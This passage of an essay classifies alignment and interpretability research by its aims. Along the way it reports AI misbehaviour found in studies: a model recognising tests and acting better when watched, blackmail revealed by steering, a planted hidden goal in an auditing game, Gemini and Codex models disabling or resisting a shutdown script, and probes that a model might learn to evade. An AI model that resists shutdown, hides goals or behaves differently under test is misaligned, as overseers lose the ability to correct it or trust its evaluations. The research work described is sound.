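| **Engineering** | Scaling | Training on human ratings | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

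Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves, and AI control means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Ngo uses "alignment research" for research near the bottom right and "capabilities research" for research near the top left. He puts most machine learning in neither group, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to make AI more capable in general.

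Ngo's table separates kinds of research that Stokes's scheme would group together. Someone who studies why one training algorithm works better than another may be seeking fundamental understanding and also hoping to make AI safer. Stokes would place her work in Pasteur's quadrant if both aims shaped it. Ngo would place it on the left of the behaviourist row, because he expects such work to be useful mainly for designing better training algorithms.

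That placement still relies on a prediction, though about a kind of research rather than a single project. Ngo also accepts that the exact placements are subjective. A reviewer of the post broadly agreed with his axes but preferred to ask whether research explains the mechanism that produces a behaviour. Research can examine the inside of a model and still be superficial, for example if it shows only that changing some number improves performance. The reviewer also wanted to distinguish methods that work if people can fix each failure as it appears from methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable. In the reviewer's view, approaches that do poorly on these measures are often good enough to advance capabilities but are unlikely to solve alignment.

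### Interpretability in model training

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a proposal from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows where the two tables differ. It describes how researchers could use interpretability to control what a model learns during training. Developers now mostly train a model, test it, change the training and try again. Goodfire wants to look at what each example would teach the model and then decide which of those lessons it should learn.

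Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems whose solutions are written as if by a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model, each of which has a direction *d*ᵢ in the model's internal activity. Training produces a gradient *g*ₜ at each token *t*, which shows how changes in that activity would affect the model's performance on the example. The score for feature *i* is

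*a*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σₜ *z*ᵢₜ (*d*ᵢ · *g*ₜ)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *z*ᵢₜ is how active the feature is at token *t*. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction lines up with the gradient. In the pirate example, features for pirate speech showed up alongside many others, including one for encouraging language.

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. It says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the training is meant to teach. Developers could fix the pirate problem more simply, such as by writing new solutions in ordinary English. Goodfire's larger hope is that a language model could check every example against written principles and decide what the model in training should learn from it.

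This project belongs fairly clearly in Pasteur's quadrant of Stokes's table. Goodfire wants to control training and to understand why its techniques work, what their limits are, and how they change as models grow. But a company that wanted only to train powerful models more cheaply could do the same research for the same mixture of reasons, and its work would belong in the same quadrant.

In terms of the columns of Ngo's table, a method that stops a model from talking like a pirate improves average behaviour, because that fault is common and obvious. The same method would belong much further to the right if it could stop a model from learning to deceive people when it thinks nobody is watching. One way to judge whether Goodfire's research is alignment research is therefore to ask which of these problems it addresses.

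The rows are less helpful. They run from engineering, which tries to make things work, to cognitivist science, which tries to understand how models think. Goodfire is trying to make training work by understanding how models think, so its project belongs in both the top and bottom rows. Stokes had the same problem with Pasteur, who belonged at both ends of the line from basic to applied research, and solved it by replacing the line with two axes. A table for alignment research could keep Stokes's two questions and add Ngo's columns as a third.

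Even that table would not show whether the project makes AI safer. Goodfire expects its method to help align models and to help them learn more from fewer examples, which would make capable models cheaper to train. The second benefit may come without the first, since a method that removes most unwanted lessons but misses one hidden aim can save a developer money but may be useless for safety. Goodfire says it is not trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But it also expects to publish a substantial amount of its interpretability research, and other companies may use it for other purposes.

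The method could also damage interpretability as a safety test. Some researchers want to use interpretability to check finished models, but the check is unreliable if a model has learned to evade it during training. Goodfire takes this concern seriously but reports an encouraging result. It rewarded a model for not making things up, using a probe, which is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training could not easily learn to evade it. After billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect invented statements in the trained model.

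Invented statements are easier to study than hidden aims because people can check them against the facts. For more general protection, Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools such as sparse autoencoders during training and keeping more thorough ones for the final test. It acknowledges that this would work less well if all the tools shared the same assumptions about how models represent things. Researchers could measure that risk by planting a hidden aim in a model, using the lightweight tools to train it away, and then checking whether they could use the reserved tools to distinguish a model that had lost the aim from one that had only learned to hide it.

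## Whether research with both aims achieves more

Stokes argued mostly from examples, nearly all of them famous successes. Pasteur's career proves that someone can pursue both understanding and use and succeed at both, but it doesn't show how such research usually turns out, or whether it achieves more than research with a single aim. Anyone who recommends use-inspired basic research to a whole field, as the ICML paper does with its appeal to innovation economics, needs evidence about ordinary projects, including forgotten ones.

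Economists and science policy researchers have gathered some evidence on whether research with both aims achieves more, mostly by tracing links between scientific papers and patents. A patent lists earlier work relevant to the invention. With a large enough database, researchers can find the papers that came out of a grant and check whether later patents cite them.

### Basic and applied grants in medicine

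*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked 365,380 grants to patents, covering almost all the grants that the US National Institutes of Health made between 1980 and 2007. About 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, usually owned by a university or hospital, but 31 percent produced research that private companies' patents later cited.

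They also asked whether applied grants did better than basic ones. Since basic research has no agreed definition, they tried several rough measures. One counted a grant as disease-oriented if software matched its abstract to at least one disease in a standard list of medical terms. Companies' patents cited research from 35 percent of the disease-oriented grants and 30 percent of the others. Research involving humans did no better than other research. It made little difference whether the agency had asked for work on a particular problem or a scientist had proposed it. Even among grants unrelated to disease, work on simple organisms led to patents almost as often as work on animals closer to humans.

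Li and colleagues found little support for doubts about the value of basic research, and equally little for claims that it has a much larger impact. They suggest that the distinction between basic and applied research may not help funders much. That conclusion fits Stokes's view, but the study doesn't test his claim. Each measure places grants on a single scale, so it can't separate use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) from purely applied research (Edison). A disease-oriented grant might pay for research into the cause of a disease or for a trial of a new dose. Suppose the two kinds were equally common, and patents cited work from 50 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. The average would still be 35 percent, and it wouldn't show the large advantage for Pasteur's kind of research.

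The answer may also depend on whether one counts all patents or only those that led to a medicine. Ke (2019), in *An analysis of the evolution of science-technology linkage in biomedicine*, studied more than a million life science patents and scored the papers they cited on a scale from basic to clinical. The papers tended to be basic, but a significant portion of those cited by patents on approved drugs were clinical.

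Counting direct citations also misses theoretical work that influenced an invention only through a later paper. To capture these indirect links, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Ben Jones measured the citation distance between papers and patents in 2017. A paper is one step from a patent that cites it, two steps if the patent cites another paper that cites it, and so on. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) reports that Ahmadpoor and Jones found direct links for only 1.41 million of 32 million papers, or 4.4 percent. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) uses their distance measure to examine whether patents closer to science are worth more to companies. But a paper's distance from an invention doesn't show whether its author had the invention in mind, so this method can't distinguish use-inspired basic research (Pasteur's quadrant) from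 pure basic research (Bohr's).

### Energy awards that yield a paper and a patent

The US Department of Energy separates basic research, which its Office of Science funds, from applied research, which its energy technology offices fund. The exception is the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which the government modelled on the military research agency DARPA and meant to span both.

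In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) used ARPA-E, an agency within the department, to test their expectation that much energy research is more productive when nobody has to label it basic or applied. In a sample of nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, ARPA-E's awards were significantly more likely than similar awards elsewhere in the department to produce both a publication and a patent. In a working paper, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017) put the odds of producing both at least five times higher and reported no harm to the production of scientific knowledge.

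The think tank ITIF repeated this as "five times more likely" in its *Fact of the Week* (2018), which overstates a fivefold difference in odds. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If 20 percent of other awards produced both a paper and a patent, their odds would be 0.25. Five times those odds is 1.25, or a probability of 56 percent, which is less than three times as likely. Five times the odds is close to five times the probability only when the outcome is rare.

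This is the best evidence here against Bush's fear that applied research drives out pure research, because an agency that wanted new technology got patents and its researchers went on publishing. The same results are weaker evidence that pursuing both aims at once makes research more productive. A company that spent two years on engineering and then wrote up a surprising measurement would count as a success, even though it may have switched aims in the way Crawford describes. Goldstein and Narayanamurti could also count only early results, because the oldest awards were a few years old.

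### "Pasteur scientists" in Japan

Baba, Shichijo and Sedita (2009), in *How do collaborations with universities affect firms' innovative performance?*, looked for scientists like Pasteur in one Japanese industry, which makes titanium dioxide coatings that break down dirt and bacteria when exposed to light. Akira Fujishima and Kazuhito Hashimoto of the University of Tokyo discovered much of the basic science and worked with TOTO, a maker of bathroom fixtures. Hashimoto wanted to stop the fixtures from turning yellow, but TOTO's researchers told him that this wouldn't sell unless the coating also removed odours. TOTO began selling antibacterial tiles in 1994. The discovery in 1995 that ultraviolet light makes water spread across the coated surface led to self-cleaning tiles and films that stop car mirrors from fogging.

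To see whether this was typical, Baba and colleagues studied 455 firms with at least five patent applications in the field. They compared each firm's total number of applications with the number it had filed jointly with different kinds of researchers. They called researchers "Pasteur scientists" if their organisation had both many patent applications and many citations per paper, "Edison scientists" if it had only many patent applications, and "Star scientists" if it had only many citations per paper.

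| **Group** | **Patent applications** | **Citations per paper** | **Organisations** | **Coefficient (standard error)** | **Firm's patents if joint applications double** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteur | More than 10 | More than 2.56 | 23 | 0.171 (0.057) | 13% more |
| Edison | More than 10 | 2.56 or fewer | 19 | 0.134 (0.070) | 10% more |
| Star | 10 or fewer | More than 2.56 | 31 | 0.019 (0.087) | No clear change |

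The percentages come from raising 2 to the power of the coefficient. Baba and colleagues report a 1.13 percent increase for the Pasteur group, but their footnote gives a multiplier of 1.13, which is a 13 percent increase.

Baba and colleagues conclude that firms in this field should look for Pasteur scientists. Their results hardly support preferring Pasteur scientists to Edison scientists, because the gap between the two coefficients is smaller than the standard error of either. The evidence for preferring them to Star scientists is also weak. Baba and colleagues say a test showed that the Pasteur and Star coefficients differ, but they report a test statistic of 0.23, and it would have to exceed 3.84 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Either the figure is a misprint or the study did not establish the difference.

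Joint patents are also counted twice, once as collaboration and once as part of the firm's output. Baba and colleagues acknowledge this but think it can't matter much, because only about a tenth of the patents were joint. Another problem is that successful firms may find it easier to attract well-known partners.

The same researchers later asked whether Pasteur scientists do better science. In *How does the entrepreneurial orientation of scientists affect their scientific performance?*, Shichijo, Sedita and Baba (2013) classified 66 laboratory heads in the field, again by patents and average citations, and examined 1,957 of their papers. The 21 Pasteur scientists had published about 61 papers each, compared with about 21 each for the 13 Bohr scientists, and their papers covered more disciplines. On average, having a Bohr scientist as an author was associated with more citations than having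 a Pasteur scientist. But among the most-cited quarter of papers, having a Pasteur scientist as an author was associated with about 25 percent more citations, while having a Bohr scientist made no clear difference.

One reading is that people with both aims take more risks, so they have more failures and a few larger successes. That would matter to a field that hopes for breakthroughs. But Shichijo and colleagues used citations to sort researchers into groups, so their results partly reflect that sorting. They also warn against fixed labels, since a young scientist may work like Bohr until she has a secure job and then like Pasteur.

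### Aims inferred from results

Stokes classified research by what inspires it, while the two Japanese studies classify researchers by what they produced. A physicist who follows her curiosity can be counted as a Pasteur scientist if her university patents enough by-products of her work. Someone who wants both understanding and use but achieves neither is grouped with everyone else. Suppose 100 people pursue both aims and 20 of them collect many patents and many citations. A study that defines Pasteur scientists by their patents and citations will count only the 20 of the 100 who succeeded, so it can't show whether having both aims is a good strategy.

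*Anatomy of use-inspired researchers* (Tijssen, 2018) reports that a series of large surveys around the world had used Stokes's scheme over the previous decade to classify individual researchers by their orientation and performance. Tijssen's own model is a cube whose three dimensions cover research-related activities, according to Leiden University's *Pasteurs Cube*. Activities are more informative than a patent count and easier to observe than motives. However, a professor may advise a company for the money without changing the experiments she had planned.

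Another option is to ask researchers about their motives, which is closer to what Stokes meant. Amara, Olmos-Peñuela and Fernández-de-Lucio (2019), who also draw on Stokes's quadrants, considered motives such as learning where research is applied, gaining access to resources and, to a lesser extent, promotion and income.

McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong (2026) return to measuring outputs in *Translation Readiness Index*. They trained a program on the titles and abstracts of 20,610 papers, of which 9,431 described the same invention as a patent. Given one paper of each kind, the program scores the one with a patent higher about 77 percent of the time. It picks up on wording, because papers with patents tend to use the language of designing and building, and the others the language of observing and explaining. To check the index, McCarthy and colleagues compared it with a list of "use-inspired"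 researchers, by which they mean people who both publish and patent. The index may well help a university find inventions early, but it is weak evidence of what guided the research, and an author could presumably raise her score by rewriting the abstract.

Differences in scientists' ability also complicate the comparison. Poege (2019) reports in *Science quality and the value of inventions* that patents are far more likely to cite highly regarded papers, and that patents building directly on better science are worth more. In *Not like the others*, Schaper, Arts and Veugelers found that among companies' biomedical inventions, those by people who had recently written top papers had more impact. Very able scientists may therefore produce good papers and good patents whatever their aims, and a funder that attracts them will appear to have shown that working in Pasteur's quadrant helps.

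Having more strong researchers could be enough to explain the ARPA-E result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong researchers get both a paper and a patent from 40 percent of their awards, and everyone else from 4 percent. If strong researchers held 70 percent of ARPA-E's awards and 10 percent of the others, 29 percent of ARPA-E's awards would produce both, against 8 percent elsewhere. The odds would be five times as high at ARPA-E even if researchers' aims had no effect. Goldstein and Narayanamurti did compare similar awards, but similar awards can go to people of very different ability. Following the same researchers as they moved between funders, or choosing among qualified applicants by lottery, would give more convincing evidence.

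### Peiris's defence of curiosity

In *Discovery is not the opposite of application*, the cosmologist Peiris (2026) concludes, like Stokes, that the two aims don't conflict, but her purpose is to defend curiosity-driven research. She was responding to proposed cuts in the United States and to a reorganisation of British research funding around economic growth. She calls the choice between discovery and application a "zero-sum illusion", because the same groups produce both with the same money.

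Peiris's main example is the search for gravitational waves, which Britain funded for over forty years before the first detection in 2015. Researchers at Glasgow used what they had learned from suspending the detectors' mirrors to build a small gravity sensor, which now monitors volcanoes. Others used their experience of measuring tiny vibrations to turn stem cells into bone-building cells. Peiris argues that Britain would have lost both if it had separated discovery from application.

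But practical use did not guide this search. Peiris says the researchers who transform medicine and industry do so "not because they planned to". The physicists would have built the same detectors even without volcanoes to monitor, so by Stokes's standard their work was pure basic research with valuable by-products. The later work on bone cells may well belong in Pasteur's quadrant. Peiris gives evidence only about groups, and a group can do both kinds of research without any single project having both aims.

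Peiris cites estimates that British research council spending returns about ten times the investment in GDP, and that American research returns roughly five dollars per dollar. Both are averages over many kinds of past research, so they don't show what curiosity-driven work returns, or what additional spending would return. Peiris objects when the British funding agency groups different kinds of research together in this way. The agency says over half its budget supports curiosity-driven research, but she finds that only 8.8 percent reaches projects that scientists propose and their peers review. She also chose examples that succeeded, and discloses that she has received public funding for curiosity-driven research.

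Her statistical argument is more interesting. She says the returns from basic research have infinite variance and are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous successes account for much of the total. On this view, broad cuts are dangerous because they reduce the chance of finding the next one. She cites a theoretical paper about how such distributions arise, which contains no data on research returns.

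Ke counted how many times US patents cite each biomedical paper. Of the papers that patents cite, 45 percent have a single citation, while a few have thousands. Above 45 citations, the counts roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of *x* citations is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), with *α* = 2.93. Such a distribution has a finite average if *α* is greater than 2, but a finite variance only if *α* is greater than 3. Ke's estimate agrees with Peiris, but only narrowly, because it is just below 3.

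Infinite variance does not by itself mean that a few successes dominate. On a power law, the top fraction *q* of papers receives a share

*q*^((*α* − 2)/(*α* − 1))

of all the citations. With *α* = 2.93, the top 1 percent gets about 11 percent of them. With *α* = 2.1, it would get about 66 percent. The returns from research may be much more concentrated than patent citations are, but Peiris's argument depends on how concentrated, and neither she nor Ke has measured that.

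Heavy tails also support making many varied attempts more than they support curiosity-driven research in particular. If research with a practical aim has equally rare and equally large successes, cutting it loses just as much as cutting curiosity-driven research. There is some evidence that it might. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more likely to have very high or very low value. This supports bringing science and invention together at least as much as it supports leaving scientists alone.

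### What carries over to alignment

The most useful result for alignment is that none of the studies found that aiming at a use did much harm to the science. In energy research and Japanese materials science, people who produced useful things kept producing science, and disease-oriented medical grants did about as well as other medical grants. It would be surprising if attention to a use ruined research on neural networks. This is somewhat reassuring for people who want more use-inspired alignment research, but it doesn't show that such research would get better results.

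Patents are the main obstacle to a stronger conclusion because they record inventions that somebody wants to own. A cheaper way to train models might be patented, while a discovery that leads a company to withhold a dangerous model would not, so a study that counted patents could mistake progress in capabilities for progress in safety. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, found that among 117,590 papers cited in patents, those that also appeared in policy documents had fewer patent citations. They suggest that patents may favour commercial innovations over work on society's problems. McCarthy and colleagues likewise warn that their index can undervalue fields that have their influence through public policy or open-source software. Much alignment research has its influence in these ways.

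Counting scientific citations instead would not help much. In Ke's biomedical sample, the rank correlation between how often patents cite a paper and how often other papers do was only 0.228, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alignment researchers' admiration for a paper may be an equally poor guide to whether anyone can use it.

The time scales also differ. For most of the papers Ke studied, citations in patents lagged behind citations in other papers by a median of six years. Li and colleagues, who followed some grants for 25 years, found that grants unrelated to disease may take longer to produce patents on approved drugs but go on producing them for longer. If alignment is at all similar, research closer to a use would look better to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years than to someone who expects it in thirty, even if research further from a use eventually achieved as much.

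The Japanese coatings may have succeeded partly because Hashimoto's partners knew what customers wanted and anyone could see whether a tile stayed clean. An alignment researcher can have a similar partner if a company needs a better monitor for a model it already runs, but not if she is working on scheming in models that don't exist yet, because nobody can tell her whether her method works on them.

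Funders of alignment research could run a better study. Before the work begins, they could record what each researcher is trying to find out and for what use, and they could later keep the failed projects in the sample. Outside testers could then measure whether the resulting methods catch planted flaws or predict how new models fail. But the field is small, and small comparisons are unreliable when a few projects produce most of the value. If one approach has a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough per project and another has a 2 percent chance, then with 100 projects each, the worse approach has about a 39 percent chance of producing at least as many breakthroughs as the better one.

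## Whether interpretability is use-inspired basic research

No study has yet followed interpretability projects from their stated aims to their results. But some researchers have written frankly about why they chose particular experiments. From their accounts, we can ask whether a given project would have gone differently if the researchers had not had a practical use in mind, or if they had not wanted to understand what they were studying. The answers vary, even among projects that used the same tool.

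### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull the concepts apart. It takes a list of numbers *x*, which records the model's activity at one point, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original activity by adding up a direction *d*ᵢ for each active feature:

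*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the original. The second part penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped the method would make any activity inside a model readable. The team spent much of 2024 improving technical scores that measured the error for a given number of active features. The scores improved, and researchers applied the method to the largest models without failures, but neither result showed whether the team's hope was justified.

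An error of zero would have been excellent news, but nobody expected it, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be. One difficulty is that the error weights activity by size, not importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal for "this is a test" makes up 0.5 percent of the variation in a model's activity. One autoencoder might reproduce 90 percent of the variation but lose that signal, while another reproduces 80 percent and keeps it. The first has the lower error, but anyone worried about models that recognise tests needs the second. Larger autoencoders also find new concepts in what smaller ones leave out, so the missing part is not just noise.

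The team learned more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information but were worse on English-only data. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model.

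Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study why models make up facts when they came across features that seemed to show whether the model had information about the person or thing it was asked about. By changing these features, they could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset to study it.

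These projects belong in different cells of Stokes's table. If the people working on reconstruction error had stopped caring about safety, they would still have tried a design with a lower error next. The team now regrets roughly this, and it makes the work pure basic research despite the motives behind it. The probing experiments aimed at both use and understanding, because the team wanted detectors that would keep working and was testing an idea about why readable features should make them do so. The failure led the team to move its effort elsewhere.

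Other researchers have continued to work on sparse autoencoders, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* in June 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several of their faults, including features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start. The last fault is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the model, because it means some features partly reflect the autoencoder itself.

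The method may also solve a smaller problem than people thought. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) returned to studying single neurons, using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

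Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could repair. The result applies to strong activations, and some neurons have several unrelated roles. Still, if other models are similar, researchers may have spent years building translations of neurons they could often have interpreted directly.

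None of these tests depends on a use, so this work also looks like pure basic research, even though it comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers on the neuron study. This interest shows that a possible buyer expects the research to be valuable, but it doesn't show that a use guided the research.

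### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic was about to release the model but no longer had a reliable way to measure how it would behave.

Jack Lindsey's group got a direction *v* for recognising tests from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activity:

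*x*′ = *x* − *kv*

The measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler steering method, although the DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have expected them to make such steering easier.

Nanda opened his talk on his team's change of direction with this case. His team thinks it shows that researchers can do important work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. The team also sees the key result as an application, which seems to place the work in Edison's quadrant, pure applied research.

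The details are closer to Pasteur's quadrant. Many directions stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail more often, so the researchers had to explore further to understand what was happening. Someone who only wanted the model to stop mentioning tests could have kept the first direction that worked.

Another possible explanation for the 8 percent is that the direction included concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but an auditor has to rule it out, which requires knowing more about what the direction represents.

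She also can't choose the direction that produces the most misbehaviour. If twenty directions all leave the true rate at 5 percent and she tries each one in 100 scenarios, the highest measured rate will average more than 9 percent by chance alone. She should choose a direction by how well it suppresses the recognition of tests before looking at the misbehaviour. The project therefore belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, though fairly low on the axis for understanding. The audit determined what the researchers studied and gave them a reason to understand more than a quick fix required.

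### A planted goal and a confused model

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the hidden-goal exercise, also known as the auditing game, and sparse autoencoders proved useful for extracting the goal. But the DeepMind team thinks it is highly unclear whether the solutions that relied on searching the training documents would work on a goal nobody had planted.

The use shaped the game, since someone who was only curious about neural networks would have had no reason to plant a goal and hide it from her colleagues. The same task can produce research in two different cells, because how much understanding it requires depends on how the players approach it. Players who found the goal by searching the documents learned little about the model, so their work was pure applied research. Others found it in the model's activity and learned something they could try on a model without suspicious documents.

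In the shutdown study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of mathematics problems and sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions included the words "please let us shut you down". The DeepMind team wanted to know whether this behaviour was misalignment or had a harmless explanation.

Looking inside such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, and its written reasoning already showed confusion. The model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they stopped there "because it worked."

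This was good research, but the explanation it produced covered only one model in one situation. The researchers did not go on to ask when models in general resolve such conflicts in the wrong way. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculated that models trained for coding might treat the script as a puzzle, but couldn't check because it had no access to their internals. Researchers working in Pasteur's quadrant would have studied this exception next. The project is closer to pure applied research. It also isn't interpretability in the usual sense, because nobody examined the model's internal workings.

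### Circuits in sparse networks

In their work on sparse circuits, OpenAI researchers including Gao asked whether training a network differently could make it easier to understand. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others. The researchers trained small language models in which almost all the connections had a weight of zero. They then removed every part of a model that it didn't need for a simple task and studied what remained.

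In the circuit for closing quotations, one part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a third carries this information to the point where the quotation ends. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. The DeepMind team acknowledges some progress on networks built to be understandable, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

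Gao has a serious use in mind, telling whether a model is scheming, but it is much less clear that this use affected which circuits he studied. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Karpathy and colleagues had already found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths in an older kind of network in 2015. Quotation marks are attractive to study because the right answer is obvious and the mechanism is small, and those reasons would appeal equally to someone with no interest in safety.

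Some evidence suggests that the work is use-inspired. A scientist who was only curious about neural networks might have preferred to study ordinary ones, and would not necessarily have given up so much efficiency to get a model that people can check. On balance, though, the work is pure basic research within a programme with a practical aim.

Practical use also has little influence on the course of much research that aims at complete understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Such a scan would be useful, but its use is too general to help a researcher decide which part of a model to examine first.

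### Exploring first and checking last

Lindsey's group, which had five members when the DeepMind team described it, starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour. The researchers try whatever might help, such as examining features, training probes, steering the model, or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. They keep going until they think they know what is happening, and only then look for a task that would confirm their explanation.

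One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers noticed that the direction along which their measurements varied most seemed to correspond to how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could then test whether a model held at a high value on that direction would flatter users less and resist attempts to make it break its rules, without losing any abilities. The DeepMind team says the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to define such tasks at the start.

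This project's first month would have looked much the same if nobody had cared about safety, but by the end the choice of tests depended on an intended use. It is a good example of research that moves from Bohr's cell to Pasteur's, so a funder's classification of it would have depended on when they made it.

The DeepMind team supervised a similar project, in which Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin Moreno compared a model trained to reason at length with the same model before that training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the earlier model was decent at going back and correcting itself. They suspected that it already had this ability but didn't use it at the right times. To check, they had the earlier model write the answers and used the trained one only to determine when it should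 go back, which recovered a substantial part of the improvement. This was mostly pure basic research, because they were trying to find out what the training had taught and no particular safety problem guided their next steps.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, combined the two aims more closely. They wanted to know how a model comes to withhold an answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so they could not tell from the score alone whether the model had withheld the right answer or failed to work it out.

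They traced the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to draw on. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. The researchers could have deleted the sentence about harm if they wanted only correct answers, or chosen a less sensitive behaviour if they wanted only to understand attention. These are preliminary results on an artificial task, but the project is one of the clearest cases of use-inspired basic research in the field.

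### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its emphasis. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise.

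One reason he gives is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that there are now incidents to explain, including AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was thinking when it acted.

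The decline of written reasoning weakens the case for stopping early. The shutdown study was short because Gemini's confusion was obvious from what it wrote. If a future model does the same thing but writes nothing revealing, researchers will have to look inside it and work out how it represents conflicting instructions. Solving the same practical problem would then take more basic research.

The change also leaves fewer people with complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, since Google DeepMind's team had already given it up. Anthropic's page introducing its team describes the same trend, from mapping mechanisms towards studying how real models behave. But a list of priorities only shows what a team intends. If the basic science in the new programme would go ahead unchanged without the safety work, the programme contains research in two cells rather than one kind of research with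 both aims.

Two other results from 2026 show how hard this can be to judge. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its work. The original tool uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output number would change if each internal number changed slightly. It averages them over many positions in text, but some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. The new version sorts positions into groups with similar activity, fits a Jacobian *J*ₖ to each group, and combines them with learned weights:

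*J* = Σ *w*ₖ*J*ₖ

In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad groups. In the researchers' tests, the improved tool more reliably showed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. Showing these results is a better goal than low reconstruction error because people want to know them. The tool could help detect thoughts that a model doesn't write down, but a researcher with no interest in safety might have made all the same improvements.

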